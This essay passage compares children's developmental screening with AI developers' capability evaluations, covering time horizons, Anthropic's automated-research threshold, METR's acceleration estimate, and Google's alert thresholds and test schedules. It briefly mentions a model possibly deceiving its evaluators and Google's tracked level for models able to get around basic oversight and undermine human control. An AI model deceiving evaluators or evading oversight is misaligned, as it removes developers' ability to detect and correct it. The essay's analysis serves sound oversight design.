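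A model with a time horizon of ten hours cannot do everything that a person can do in ten hours. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and the model fails half of those that take a person ten hours. The time a person needs is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because models fail visual puzzles that people solve in moments. The scale gets more expensive to extend as models improve, because each new task requires skilled people willing to spend days on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

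Expert scores and time horizons correspond to a child's height rather than age. To turn them into a growth chart, someone has to plot them against a stand-in for age, either months or compute, and that choice affects the shape of the curve.

### What training does that growth does not

Children gain skills slowly and mostly keep them. When a toddler loses words they had learned, doctors investigate promptly, because regression can be a sign of autism or a neurological disease. A model can lose a skill in a short round of training meant to improve something else, and the loss may be harmless. Developers sometimes remove knowledge on purpose, by filtering the training data or training the model to forget, but researchers have repeatedly restored such knowledge with a little more training. A low score may therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested, whereas a paediatrician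 could expect a similar result to hold for months.

A developer can also copy a model and train each copy differently. One becomes a coding assistant, another a small and cheap version, and a third goes to a customer who trains it on private data. Each of these descends from the model the experts assessed but differs from it somewhat.

Somebody has to decide which modified models count as new. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This rule is easy to apply and will spare many small businesses a lot of paperwork, but the amount of compute is a poor guide to danger. Further training on virology data could use far less than a third of the original compute and still change the skill that matters. Google's check on a new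 version's origin, size, data and scores is harder to apply consistently, but it at least takes the data into account.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models on a given date and some internal ones. It expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. In an appendix to the February 2026 report, Anthropic describes the continuity between Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, partly as evidence that the new model was not deceiving its evaluators. This is a reasonable argument, but a developer has to show continuity afresh for each model, whereas a clinician can assume that a two-year-old is the same person as last year.

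### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

Google's alert thresholds work only if models reach the lower level some time before the higher one. If abilities can improve suddenly, a model might pass both between two assessments.

The classic evidence for jumps is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring was often responsible. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model is equally reliable on each:

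| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The score barely changes as the model improves from 50% to 70%, but rises sharply with the smaller improvement from 80% to 95%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the apparent jump became a gradual rise.

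This is only partly reassuring. Building a weapon also takes many steps, and an attacker gains little from completing only most of them, so the danger may follow the right-hand column even when the underlying skill follows the left. Evaluators should therefore score the steps separately, because the warning will appear in those scores.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether general ability advances in large jumps. Time horizons have grown fairly steadily for years, across many models and several companies, which is hard to reconcile with frequent large jumps. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above its predecessors' trend on the company's index of overall capability, with perhaps eight months' progress in two. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but withheld the details. The company probably also used much more training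 compute than before. If so, the apparent jump may look quite ordinary when capability is plotted against compute instead of time.

How often one measures also matters. Lampl and colleagues measured infants as often as daily and reported in 1992 that they grew in short bursts, with days or weeks of no growth in between. Other researchers disputed this, but growth would look smooth in monthly measurements either way. AI models present the opposite problem, because progress inside a company may be smooth but look abrupt to outsiders, who see only the releases.

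A jump by one model also does not show that the pace has changed for good. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, suggests that companies may be scaling up new training methods from a very low starting point, which would give a burst of progress that later fades. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, describes how total revenue can speed up without any company growing faster. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A chart of the best model from any company could bend upwards for the same reason, even if no company were improving faster than before.

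### A threshold on the rate of change

A growth chart can raise concern about a child whose weight is still ordinary, because the child's weight gain has departed from its earlier pattern. A threshold on the rate of AI progress can similarly raise concern while capabilities are still ordinary. It also works without a single individual to follow over time, because it tracks successive models from the same developer.

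Such a threshold can give a warning that tests of a single model would miss. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report in May, objected that the company's argument had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could do all of it. Under Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in either of two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress might accelerate dramatically. The second route has several conditions:

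- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the pace.
- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
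- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Double" has a precise meaning here, which is as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9. Doubled progress is therefore 81-fold growth in one year. It is tempting to answer 18, but growth that compounds has to be compared by logarithms:

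pace relative to baseline = log(growth in the year) ÷ log(growth in a baseline year)

For 81-fold growth this gives 2. For 18-fold growth it gives only 1.3.

Suppose that in this example compute keeps growing 3-fold a year, since AI researchers cannot build chip factories any faster. To reach 81, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year, which would have taken three years at the old rate. So AI would have to triple the pace of improvement in methods to double the pace of progress overall.

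Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. It reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation. Even if it is right, it does not by itself show that the threshold had been crossed.

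Anthropic has revised the definition more than once and concedes that it has been difficult to pin down. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend may simply continue. Similarly, a growth chart does not show when a child is staying on the same centile only because of tube feeding. The choice is defensible given that aim, but it means that a developer could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without crossing the threshold.

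### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the first serious outside attempt to take this measurement. A small METR team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could accelerate other developers.

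The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one overall score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
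| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values at either end that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 and 3 |

These figures are good evidence that something sped up, but they are much too imprecise to show whether the pace was above or below 2, so they can't support treating the threshold as a sharp line. Similarly, a paediatrician with scales this imprecise could not tell whether a baby had crossed a centile line.

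The drop to 1.4 is the most awkward result. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they consist of tasks that a computer can grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Popst quotes Epoch AI's finding that frontier models' rate of improvement had already nearly doubled in 2024. A baseline from before that change would make the recent pace look much more dramatic than METR's does. Anthropic's condition about the fastest extended progress suggests using the later, faster baseline. That seems right for a test meant to isolate the effect of AI, since few people think AI was doing much of the research in early 2024. But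 METR's baseline period runs into late 2025, when coding agents were already in use. If they were helping significantly by then, the baseline is too fast and the ratio too low. Like the CDC's charts, any such baseline describes how fast progress used to be, and nobody has established that the old pace was safe.

The cause matters as much as the speed, because Anthropic's definition excludes progress that comes merely from spending more. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By simple division of the main estimate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would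 have been about 1.2 times the baseline. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

### A threshold met by expectation

METR also examined whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in the summer. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers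 involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned stock market listing. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

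It makes sense to act on expectations because by the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. Zinner found that Anthropic's account of this problem changed between successive versions of the filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened.

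Paediatricians also make forecasts, using bone age to predict a child's adult height, and these predictions can influence whether they treat early puberty. Researchers have compared such predictions with the heights children eventually reached, so doctors know roughly how far off they tend to be. Anthropic's forecasts have no such public record. As Zinner notes, the company did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from describing evidence that included forecasts for future models.

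## Setting the cut-off

After choosing markers and something to measure them against, the designer has to decide which scores count as positive. The scores of delayed and healthy children overlap on every quick test, and there is no reason to expect less overlap between dangerous and harmless models. A cut-off that flags more of the true cases will therefore tend to flag more healthy children or harmless models too. Flagging more children means raising the cut-off, because they screen positive with low scores, while flagging more models means lowering it, because they screen positive with high scores.

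### From half of children to three quarters

The CDC's milestone checklists aren't scored, but they have a kind of cut-off, which is the share of children expected to show a skill by the age at which it is listed. That share is about 50% in lists based on average ages and at least 75% in the CDC's 2022 version.

The specialists who rebuilt the checklists rejected a 50% cut-off because it encourages adults to wait. According to *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*, they did not go up to 85% or 90% because too many children at risk would lose opportunities for an extra screen. Suppose half of children show a skill by 11 months and 90% by 16 months. A list based on averages would include it at the 12-month visit. The CDC's specialists would put it on the 15-month checklist, and a 90% rule would put it on the 18-month one. Each step up spares more parents of healthy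 children needless worry, but a delayed child is noticed three months later.

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 75% makes a checklist flag fewer children. The specialists still expected the change to help find more children with delays, because they assumed that adults who had learned to ignore frequent warnings would act on rarer ones. That assumption is plausible but untested, and the specialists list the 75% rule itself among the questions that need research.

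The change was also less uniform than a switch from one percentage to the other, because the old CDC checklists did not apply a fixed percentage. Ten of the milestones kept from the old checklists even moved to a younger age.

Even a 75% milestone produces many false alarms. The checklists average 13 items. If exactly 75% of children showed each item and the items were unrelated, only about 2% of children would show all 13 (0.75¹³). At 90% per item, the figure would be 25%. Skills tend to develop together and 75% is a minimum, so many more than 2% of children will show every item. But the arithmetic helps explain why a missed milestone leads to a closer look and perhaps a screen, rather than an immediate referral to a specialist.

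### The two lines in the Ages and Stages Questionnaire

The third edition of the Ages and Stages Questionnaire (ASQ-3) produces a score and has two cut-offs. *Psychometric profile of the Ages and Stages Questionnaires, Japanese translation* (Mezawa, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes the scoring. A parent answers 30 questions, six in each of five areas: communication, large movements, fine movements, problem solving, and personal and social skills. "Yes" earns 10 points, "sometimes" earns 5 and "not yet" earns none, so each area has a score between 0 and 60.

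The cut-offs depend on the average score at each age and on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A child more than two standard deviations below the average is in the referral zone and needs further assessment. A child between one and two below is in the monitoring zone, and the instructions recommend screening again later. Among Japanese two-year-olds, the average communication score was about 46 and the standard deviation 16, so the monitoring zone runs from about 30 down to about 14, and the referral zone is below that.

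If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 2% of children would be in the referral zone for any one area. But the manual counts a child as positive if any of the five areas is in that zone. If the areas were unrelated, about 11% of children would meet this rule, only 0.5% would be in the referral zone for two or more areas, and about 58% would be in the monitoring zone or worse in at least one area. Delays tend to occur together, so the real figures will be closer together, but adding areas to a screen still adds false alarms.

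A rule based on standard deviations can also give strange results. For Japanese one-year-olds, communication scores were low on average and widely spread, which put the referral cut-off at 4.53. Scores go up in fives, so only a child with a score of zero falls below it, and a child who "sometimes" does just one of the six things is only in the monitoring zone. The American cut-off is more than 10 points higher. Using it in Japan would have flagged many more one-year-olds, most of them probably developing normally for Japan. Mezawa and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how children live, citing earlier research that also found Japanese children acquire several early skills later than American children. However, the Japanese cut-off is based on only 145 children.

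### One failed area or two

Some researchers require two areas in the referral zone instead of one. Mezawa and colleagues compared the rules in 308 children at two Tokyo clinics. While the parents filled in the questionnaire, a psychologist or speech therapist who did not know the answers tested the child on the Kyoto Scale of Psychological Development. This scale divides a child's developmental age by their actual age, and the researchers counted a result below 70% as delay. They also made the comparison with the Japanese version of the Denver test, in a largely overlapping group of 309. The published percentages and totals imply these counts:

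| Reference test and ASQ-3 rule | Delayed children missed | Other children flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto scale, one area | 4 of 101 | 106 of 207 | 96.0% | 48.8% |
| Kyoto scale, two areas | 8 of 101 | 52 of 207 | 92.1% | 74.9% |
| Denver test, one area | 58 of 238 | 18 of 71 | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Denver test, two areas | 104 of 238 | 5 of 71 | 56.3% | 93.0% |

The two-area rule looks like a good trade-off when children are assessed with the Kyoto scale, since it misses four more delayed children but spares 54 others a false alarm. It misses 46 more and spares only 13 when the Denver test is used instead. Both comparisons use the same questionnaire and rules, but the Denver test classifies more than twice as many children as delayed, including many with milder problems.

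Mezawa and colleagues prefer the two-area rule because the original Denver test is known to flag too many children. A Turkish study also supported two areas, but a Canadian study supported one, and a French study of premature babies found no advantage in two. Mezawa and colleagues suspect that these findings differ largely because the studies used different reference tests. A designer needs to decide what counts as a case before setting the cut-off.

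These totals don't show that the two-area rule is likely to miss children with a single specific delay. A child whose only problem is speech may fail one area badly and pass the other four.

The base rate matters as well. About two thirds of the children in this study had a diagnosed condition that raises the risk of delay, and a third were delayed on the Kyoto scale. At that base rate, the two-area rule spares 13 or 14 false alarms for each extra miss. If the same percentages held among 1,000 ordinary children of whom 20 were delayed, it would spare about 256 false alarms and miss less than one more child, a ratio of over 300 to 1. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Flagging more subjects pays when

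cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > extra false alarms ÷ extra true cases found

A paediatrician who thinks missing a delayed child is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral should use the one-area rule in the Tokyo clinics and the two-area rule in the ordinary population.

### Three questionnaires in ordinary clinics

A screen's performance on clinic patients is a poor guide to how it works on children in general. *Comparative Accuracy of Developmental Screening Questionnaires* (Sheldrick, Marakovitz and colleagues, 2020) reported on 1,495 families from the waiting rooms of ten practices in eastern Massachusetts. Parents filled in three questionnaires: the ASQ-3, the PEDS (Parents' Evaluation of Developmental Status) and the milestone questions from the SWYC (Survey of Well-being of Young Children). The researchers then invited every child who screened positive on any questionnaire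 for full developmental testing, along with a random tenth of those who passed all three. They needed that tenth to estimate how many delayed children the questionnaires missed.

| | ASQ-3 | SWYC | PEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, younger children (under 3½) | 89.4% | 89.0% | 79.6% |
| Sensitivity to severe delay, younger children | not above 70% | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Specificity, older children (to 5½) | 92.1% | 70.7% | 73.7% |
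| Sensitivity to mild delay, older children | 23.5% | 54.8% | 61.8% |

Among the older children, the ASQ-3 produced far fewer false alarms than the other questionnaires but detected less than half as many of the mild delays. Sheldrick and colleagues concluded that no questionnaire was superior overall. The sensitivity estimates are imprecise because few children in the sample had severe delays. The SWYC's sensitivity of 73.7%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 89%, and the differences in sensitivity among younger children were not statistically significant. Attending to parents' concerns was associated with higher sensitivity for all three questionnaires, which supports the AAP's advice to act on concerns even when a child passes the screening.

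The ASQ-3's sensitivity to severe delay is less certain. Sheldrick and colleagues' abstract lists the results above 70%, and the ASQ-3 is not among them. Later papers citing the study give different figures. *Survey of Well-being of Young Children* (Matsuura, Richter and colleagues, 2025) gives 60.0% for younger children. *Measuring child development at the 2–2½-year health and development review in England* (Lysons, Mendez Pineda and colleagues, 2026) gives 41% and attributes 60% to a different study. The 60.0% is probably right for younger children, since Matsuura and colleagues' figures for the other two questionnaires match the original study's to the decimal.

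Ages and Stages' *ASQ Parent Report Tools Comparison Chart 2025* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 86%, well above either figure, and a specificity of 85%. Across studies of the questionnaire, Cibralic and colleagues found sensitivities from 22% to 100% and specificities from 39% to 92%. Much of the variation probably comes from who was in the study. For severe delay, Lysons and colleagues report sensitivities of 33% to 61.5% in general populations but 71% to 100% in groups already at risk. Specialist clinics tend to see the more obvious cases, which are easier to detect. If AI developers tested a screen only on obvious cases, it would probably also be less sensitive to subtle ones.

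England's health department requires the ASQ-3 at the review at age 2 to 2½ to collect population statistics. It does not recommend using the questionnaire to screen individual children, because nobody has established British norms from which to set a cut-off. Practitioners in some areas use it as a screen anyway. In a focus group study that Lysons and colleagues cite, only two of 24 practitioners knew that it was meant to collect population statistics.

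### A thousand children and a second test

As a simplified example, suppose a clinic gives the ASQ-3 to 1,000 young children, 20 of whom are severely delayed. At a sensitivity of 60%, the screen flags 12 of the 20 and misses 8. At a specificity of 89.4%, it also flags 10.6% of the other 980, or about 104 children. Of the 116 children flagged, about one in ten is severely delayed.

The example treats the 980 children as all alike, but many would have mild or moderate delays. Those children would screen positive more often than the rest and might well benefit from the referral. That is probably one reason why between 20.5% and 29% of children in Massachusetts were positive on each questionnaire, compared with under 12% in the example.

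A clinic that finds 104 false alarms too many can give a second test. Suppose it has the same accuracy as the first and makes its mistakes independently:

| Procedure | Severely delayed children found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 12 | 8 | 104 | 10% |
| Two tests, both must be positive | 7 | 13 | 11 | 40% |
| Two tests, either may be positive | 17 | 3 | 197 | 8% |
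| One test, then a perfect test for those flagged | 12 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Requiring a positive result on both tests removes nearly nine tenths of the false alarms, but each test misses 40% of the delayed children who take it, so together they find only about a third of the cases. Accepting a positive result on either test misses fewer cases but nearly doubles the false alarms.

The last row matters most for designing a staged assessment. Even a perfect second test cannot find a child whom the first test did not flag. When each stage assesses only the cases the previous one flagged, the whole system cannot be more sensitive than its first stage. It therefore makes sense to let the first stage flag too many cases and have a later stage sort them, as the standard autism screen does with a follow-up interview.

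The assumption of independent mistakes is also too generous. In the example, about 16% of children with one positive result would get a second. In Massachusetts, the figure was between 35% and 60%, depending on the questionnaires. Some of this agreement must be correct, since truly delayed children should get a positive result on both. But the same parent fills in both questionnaires and is likely to repeat any misjudgement of the child. A second questionnaire will therefore remove fewer false alarms than in the table, and also lose fewer true cases. Two similar automated benchmarks given to the same model may well share mistakes too, for example if both contain questions that were in the model's training data.

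### Where to put the line for a model

Paediatric researchers have no firm standard for a good screen, but according to Lysons and colleagues they generally consider sensitivities and specificities of 70% to 80% adequate. At 70% sensitivity, a test for dangerous AI models would miss three in ten of them. Missing that many children is tolerable partly because a delayed child who passes usually has another chance to be identified, at the next screen or when a parent worries, but a developer cannot take back a dangerous model's weights after releasing them.

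The harms from the two errors also differ much more. A false alarm uses up experts' time and may delay a product, while a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. By the inequality above, a developer should keep lowering the cut-off even if catching one more dangerous model means hundreds more false alarms. Taken literally, this argument leads to flagging every model, in which case the developer might as well drop the screen and give every model the full assessment.

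For a company that produces a few major models a year, that may be the right answer, and Google does this with nearly all its new frontier models. It becomes impractical with the many later versions, so the company needs a cut-off to decide which of them to examine. False alarms then do harm beyond taking up the experts' time. If every version sets off the alarm and every examination finds nothing worrying, staff will come to treat the alarm as a formality, much as parents learned to hear "not yet" as a reason to wait.

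Developers cannot set the cut-off by following up a large sample, because there are too few models. Even with 38 true cases, the Toronto researchers could only place the checklist's sensitivity between 24% and 57%. Suppose a developer had five models that it knew to be dangerous, and its screen flagged all five. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would still run from 48% to 100%. Even that interval is too narrow, because five models from one company are too similar to count as five independent cases.

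Nobody knows the base rate either, and it will change. The share of children with a severe delay changes little from year to year, but the share of new frontier models with a given dangerous ability may go from almost none to almost all within a few years. Take a screen with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. When 2% of the models tested are dangerous, only 9% of the models it flags are dangerous, and so is about one in 785 of those that pass. When half are dangerous, 83% of the models it flags are dangerous, and so is one in 17 of those that pass. A pass on the same screen is then much less reassuring. A developer whose alarms have all been false so far may be tempted to raise the cut-off as dangerous models become more common, when it should lower it.

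Screeners must also decide whether a child needs a full assessment after failing one area or only after failing two. METR's template policy uses the equivalent of the one-area rule, since a high score on any single benchmark triggers the full assessment. That seems right for models, because a two-area rule would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology, just as it misses a child whose only problem is speech.

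### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

A developer with no population to measure can set its cut-off a certain distance short of the harm, rather than a certain number of standard deviations from the average. Google does this with the alert thresholds described in the April 2026 version of its framework, and it calls the gap between an alert threshold and the critical level its "safety buffer". An alert threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also draw on experts' judgement and other information.

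This gap resembles the ASQ-3's monitoring zone, since both lead to further examination before anyone concludes that there is a problem. Unlike the monitoring zone, though, the gap has to allow for growth. A child who develops at the normal pace stays about the same distance from the average, because the norms rise with age. A critical capability level does not rise as models improve, so even ordinary progress brings each new version closer to it.

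In the same version, Google introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower than critical levels, as alert thresholds are, but serve a different purpose. An alert threshold gives early notice of a severe harm, and a model that reaches it may not be dangerous yet. A tracked level marks a smaller harm that matters in itself, as a mild delay does in a child. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if its help to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the tracked level if such help creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

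The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. This wording sets a low cut-off, because doubt alone is enough for a positive result. Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from the model's use inside the company. Google has no tracked levels yet for cyberattacks or for manipulating people, though it may add more.

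Google sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so a model could more easily pass a tracked level unnoticed between assessments. That is reasonable if tracked levels involve less harm. But missing either level has immediate consequences, because Google treats a model that has reached neither as acceptable to develop further and release.

### How wide a buffer has to be

The model that matters is the one in use just before the next full assessment, which may be considerably more capable than the one the experts examined. The buffer therefore has to cover all the growth in between, plus any error in the measurement:

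highest safe alert threshold = capability threshold ÷ (growth until the next assessment × allowance for error)

Suppose ability, measured by something like a time horizon, doubles every four months and the next assessment is six months away. Ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. Suppose also that the model's real ability could be 40% higher than the test shows. By the next assessment, its real ability could then be about 4 times the current measurement (2.8 × 1.4), so the alert threshold should be no higher than a quarter of the capability threshold.

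If progress speeds up so that ability doubles every two months, it grows 8-fold over the same six months, and the alert threshold has to drop to about 9%. Alternatively, the developer could halve the interval between assessments, which would bring the threshold back to a quarter. Google's framework allows for more frequent evaluations or adjusted alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. It does not set the size of the buffer, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Google has reacted enough.

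The six-month buffer in this example may be too short. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability needs time to build safeguards, and if that takes three months while development continues, the buffer has to cover nine months of growth. It also has to allow for uneven growth. Claude Mythos Preview gained perhaps eight months' progress in two, which would have carried a model past a buffer meant for six months at the usual pace. On a benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring, a modest improvement in the underlying skill can use up a buffer of 20 percentage points, even if that buffer looks large.

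A developer that chooses a wide buffer accepts false alarms in advance. If the alert threshold is a quarter of the capability threshold and ability doubles every four months, the alarm will first sound about eight months early. Every version tested during those months will set it off without having the dangerous ability. The developer can at least predict this and have the experts available.

An early alarm is particularly important for one of Google's critical levels, which a model reaches when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A test for that level alone can only confirm that this has already happened, so any advance notice has to come from the alert threshold.

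Google has good reasons to be able to move an alert threshold after a false alarm, since a badly placed one wastes time. But Mezawa and colleagues calculated their new cut-offs from one group of children and checked the accuracy on another. A developer that raises its threshold because its latest model tripped it is using that model both to set the new threshold and to check it, probably with a release date approaching. If it does this for several models in a row, the buffer could shrink each time until little is left when a model really is close.

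## Deciding when to test

A buffer has to last until the next full assessment, so a developer must know when that assessment will happen to decide how large the buffer should be. A designer can set the dates in advance or wait for a trigger, an event or measurement that prompts a test regardless of the date. Paediatricians use both, and AI companies combine them in different proportions.

### Why paediatricians screen at fixed ages

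The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a screen at every check-up until 2006, when it changed to set ages (Lipkin and Macias). A child has about a dozen routine check-ups by 30 months, and only those at 9, 18 and 30 months now include a general developmental screen.

Screening ages depend on when a test can detect a delay. It also helps if doctors can act on the result, and by 18 months there are effective treatments for both movement disorders and delayed language. Finally, families already come in for check-ups at these ages, so the clinic doesn't have to persuade them to make another appointment.

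A negative result does not stay valid for long. Lipkin and Macias advise clinicians to tell parents that the child is at low risk "at this time". If a nursery or another clinic screened the child some months ago, the paediatrician may need to repeat the test, because young children change quickly.

If screening happened only at fixed ages, a child whose speech stalled at 19 months would wait 11 months for the next general screen. Surveillance can shorten that wait, since any worry can prompt an extra screen. A child with a known risk, such as a genetic condition, may need closer watching, and one who keeps causing concern may merit a formal screen at least once a year. But worry alone is not a reliable trigger, because children can have serious delays that nobody has noticed. Without routine screening, at least half of children with developmental or behavioural disorders reach kindergarten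 undetected.

### The timing rules at Anthropic and Google

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule schedules | Full assessment | Published risk report | Full assessment |
| Calendar | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Every 3–6 months | None |
| Triggers | Four-fold rise in effective compute | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one | First external release, then any later version with a material rise in capability |
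| Discretion | One officer can order an assessment | Anthropic can include extra models | Google can test more often if progress speeds up |

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full assessment of a new or existing model when either the calendar condition or the compute trigger was met. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month of the trigger.

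The two conditions complement each other. In the example of baseline progress that Anthropic later used, effective compute grows 9-fold a year, so a four-fold rise takes about seven and a half months and the calendar prompts a test first. At double that pace, the rise takes less than four months and the compute trigger prompts a test first. Because the compute trigger is based on growth, the timing of tests adjusts to a change of pace without anyone having to rewrite the rule.

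If a model came out just below a capability threshold, the officer could also shorten the interval before the next test by limiting further training to less than the usual four-fold rise until stronger safeguards were ready. Paediatricians similarly see a child with a known risk more often. They also let a parent's worry start a test, whereas Anthropic gave the power to start one to a single employee. A designer could reasonably extend that power to other staff and to outside researchers.

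Until October 2024, the calendar limit was three months. Anthropic says in its changelog that this forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped a fixed 6-fold buffer at the same time, because the science was not mature enough to determine how wide a buffer should be. With a test at every four-fold rise, the 6-fold buffer had left a 1.5-fold margin for error and delay.

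The July 2026 policy schedules publications instead of tests. Each risk report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules cover internal models more explicitly than the old ones did, but the policy no longer gives a number for "significantly", so outsiders would find it harder to show that Anthropic had missed a deadline.

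Google ties full assessments to releases and rises in capability, but sets no maximum time between assessments. This makes its alert thresholds harder to set, because they have to last until the next assessment. The quick checks after each round of post-training make a long gap less likely, but a model that Google leaves unchanged could go a long time without a full reassessment.

### How much growth fits into an interval

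Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth between two tests is then

growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

The table compares this pace with the average for 2019 to early 2025, when the doubling time was about seven months, and with a hypothetical pace twice as fast as today's.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
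|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× | 102× |

AI capabilities now grow about as much in three months as they did in six months at the older pace. If a company had kept testing every six months, the growth between tests would have nearly doubled.

Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to a time horizon of 40 hours, and the developer's best model had a horizon of 20 hours at the last test, which leaves a two-fold buffer. A model on the trend would reach about 36 hours after three months, cross the threshold after 3.6 months, and reach about 64 hours after six months. On a six-month schedule, the developer would spend 2.4 months above the threshold before the next test began.

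A four-fold buffer looks comfortable by comparison. Starting from 10 hours, the developer reaches 32 hours after six months. If the assessment takes another month, the figure is 38.5 hours by the time anyone has a result, which uses up almost the whole buffer. Rearranging the formula for the alert threshold gives the longest interval that a buffer can support:

longest interval = doubling time × log₂(buffer ÷ allowance for error) − time to test and respond

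This comes to about four and a half months with a four-fold buffer, a model 40% more able than its test results showed, and one month for the assessment. Building new safeguards would take up more of that time.

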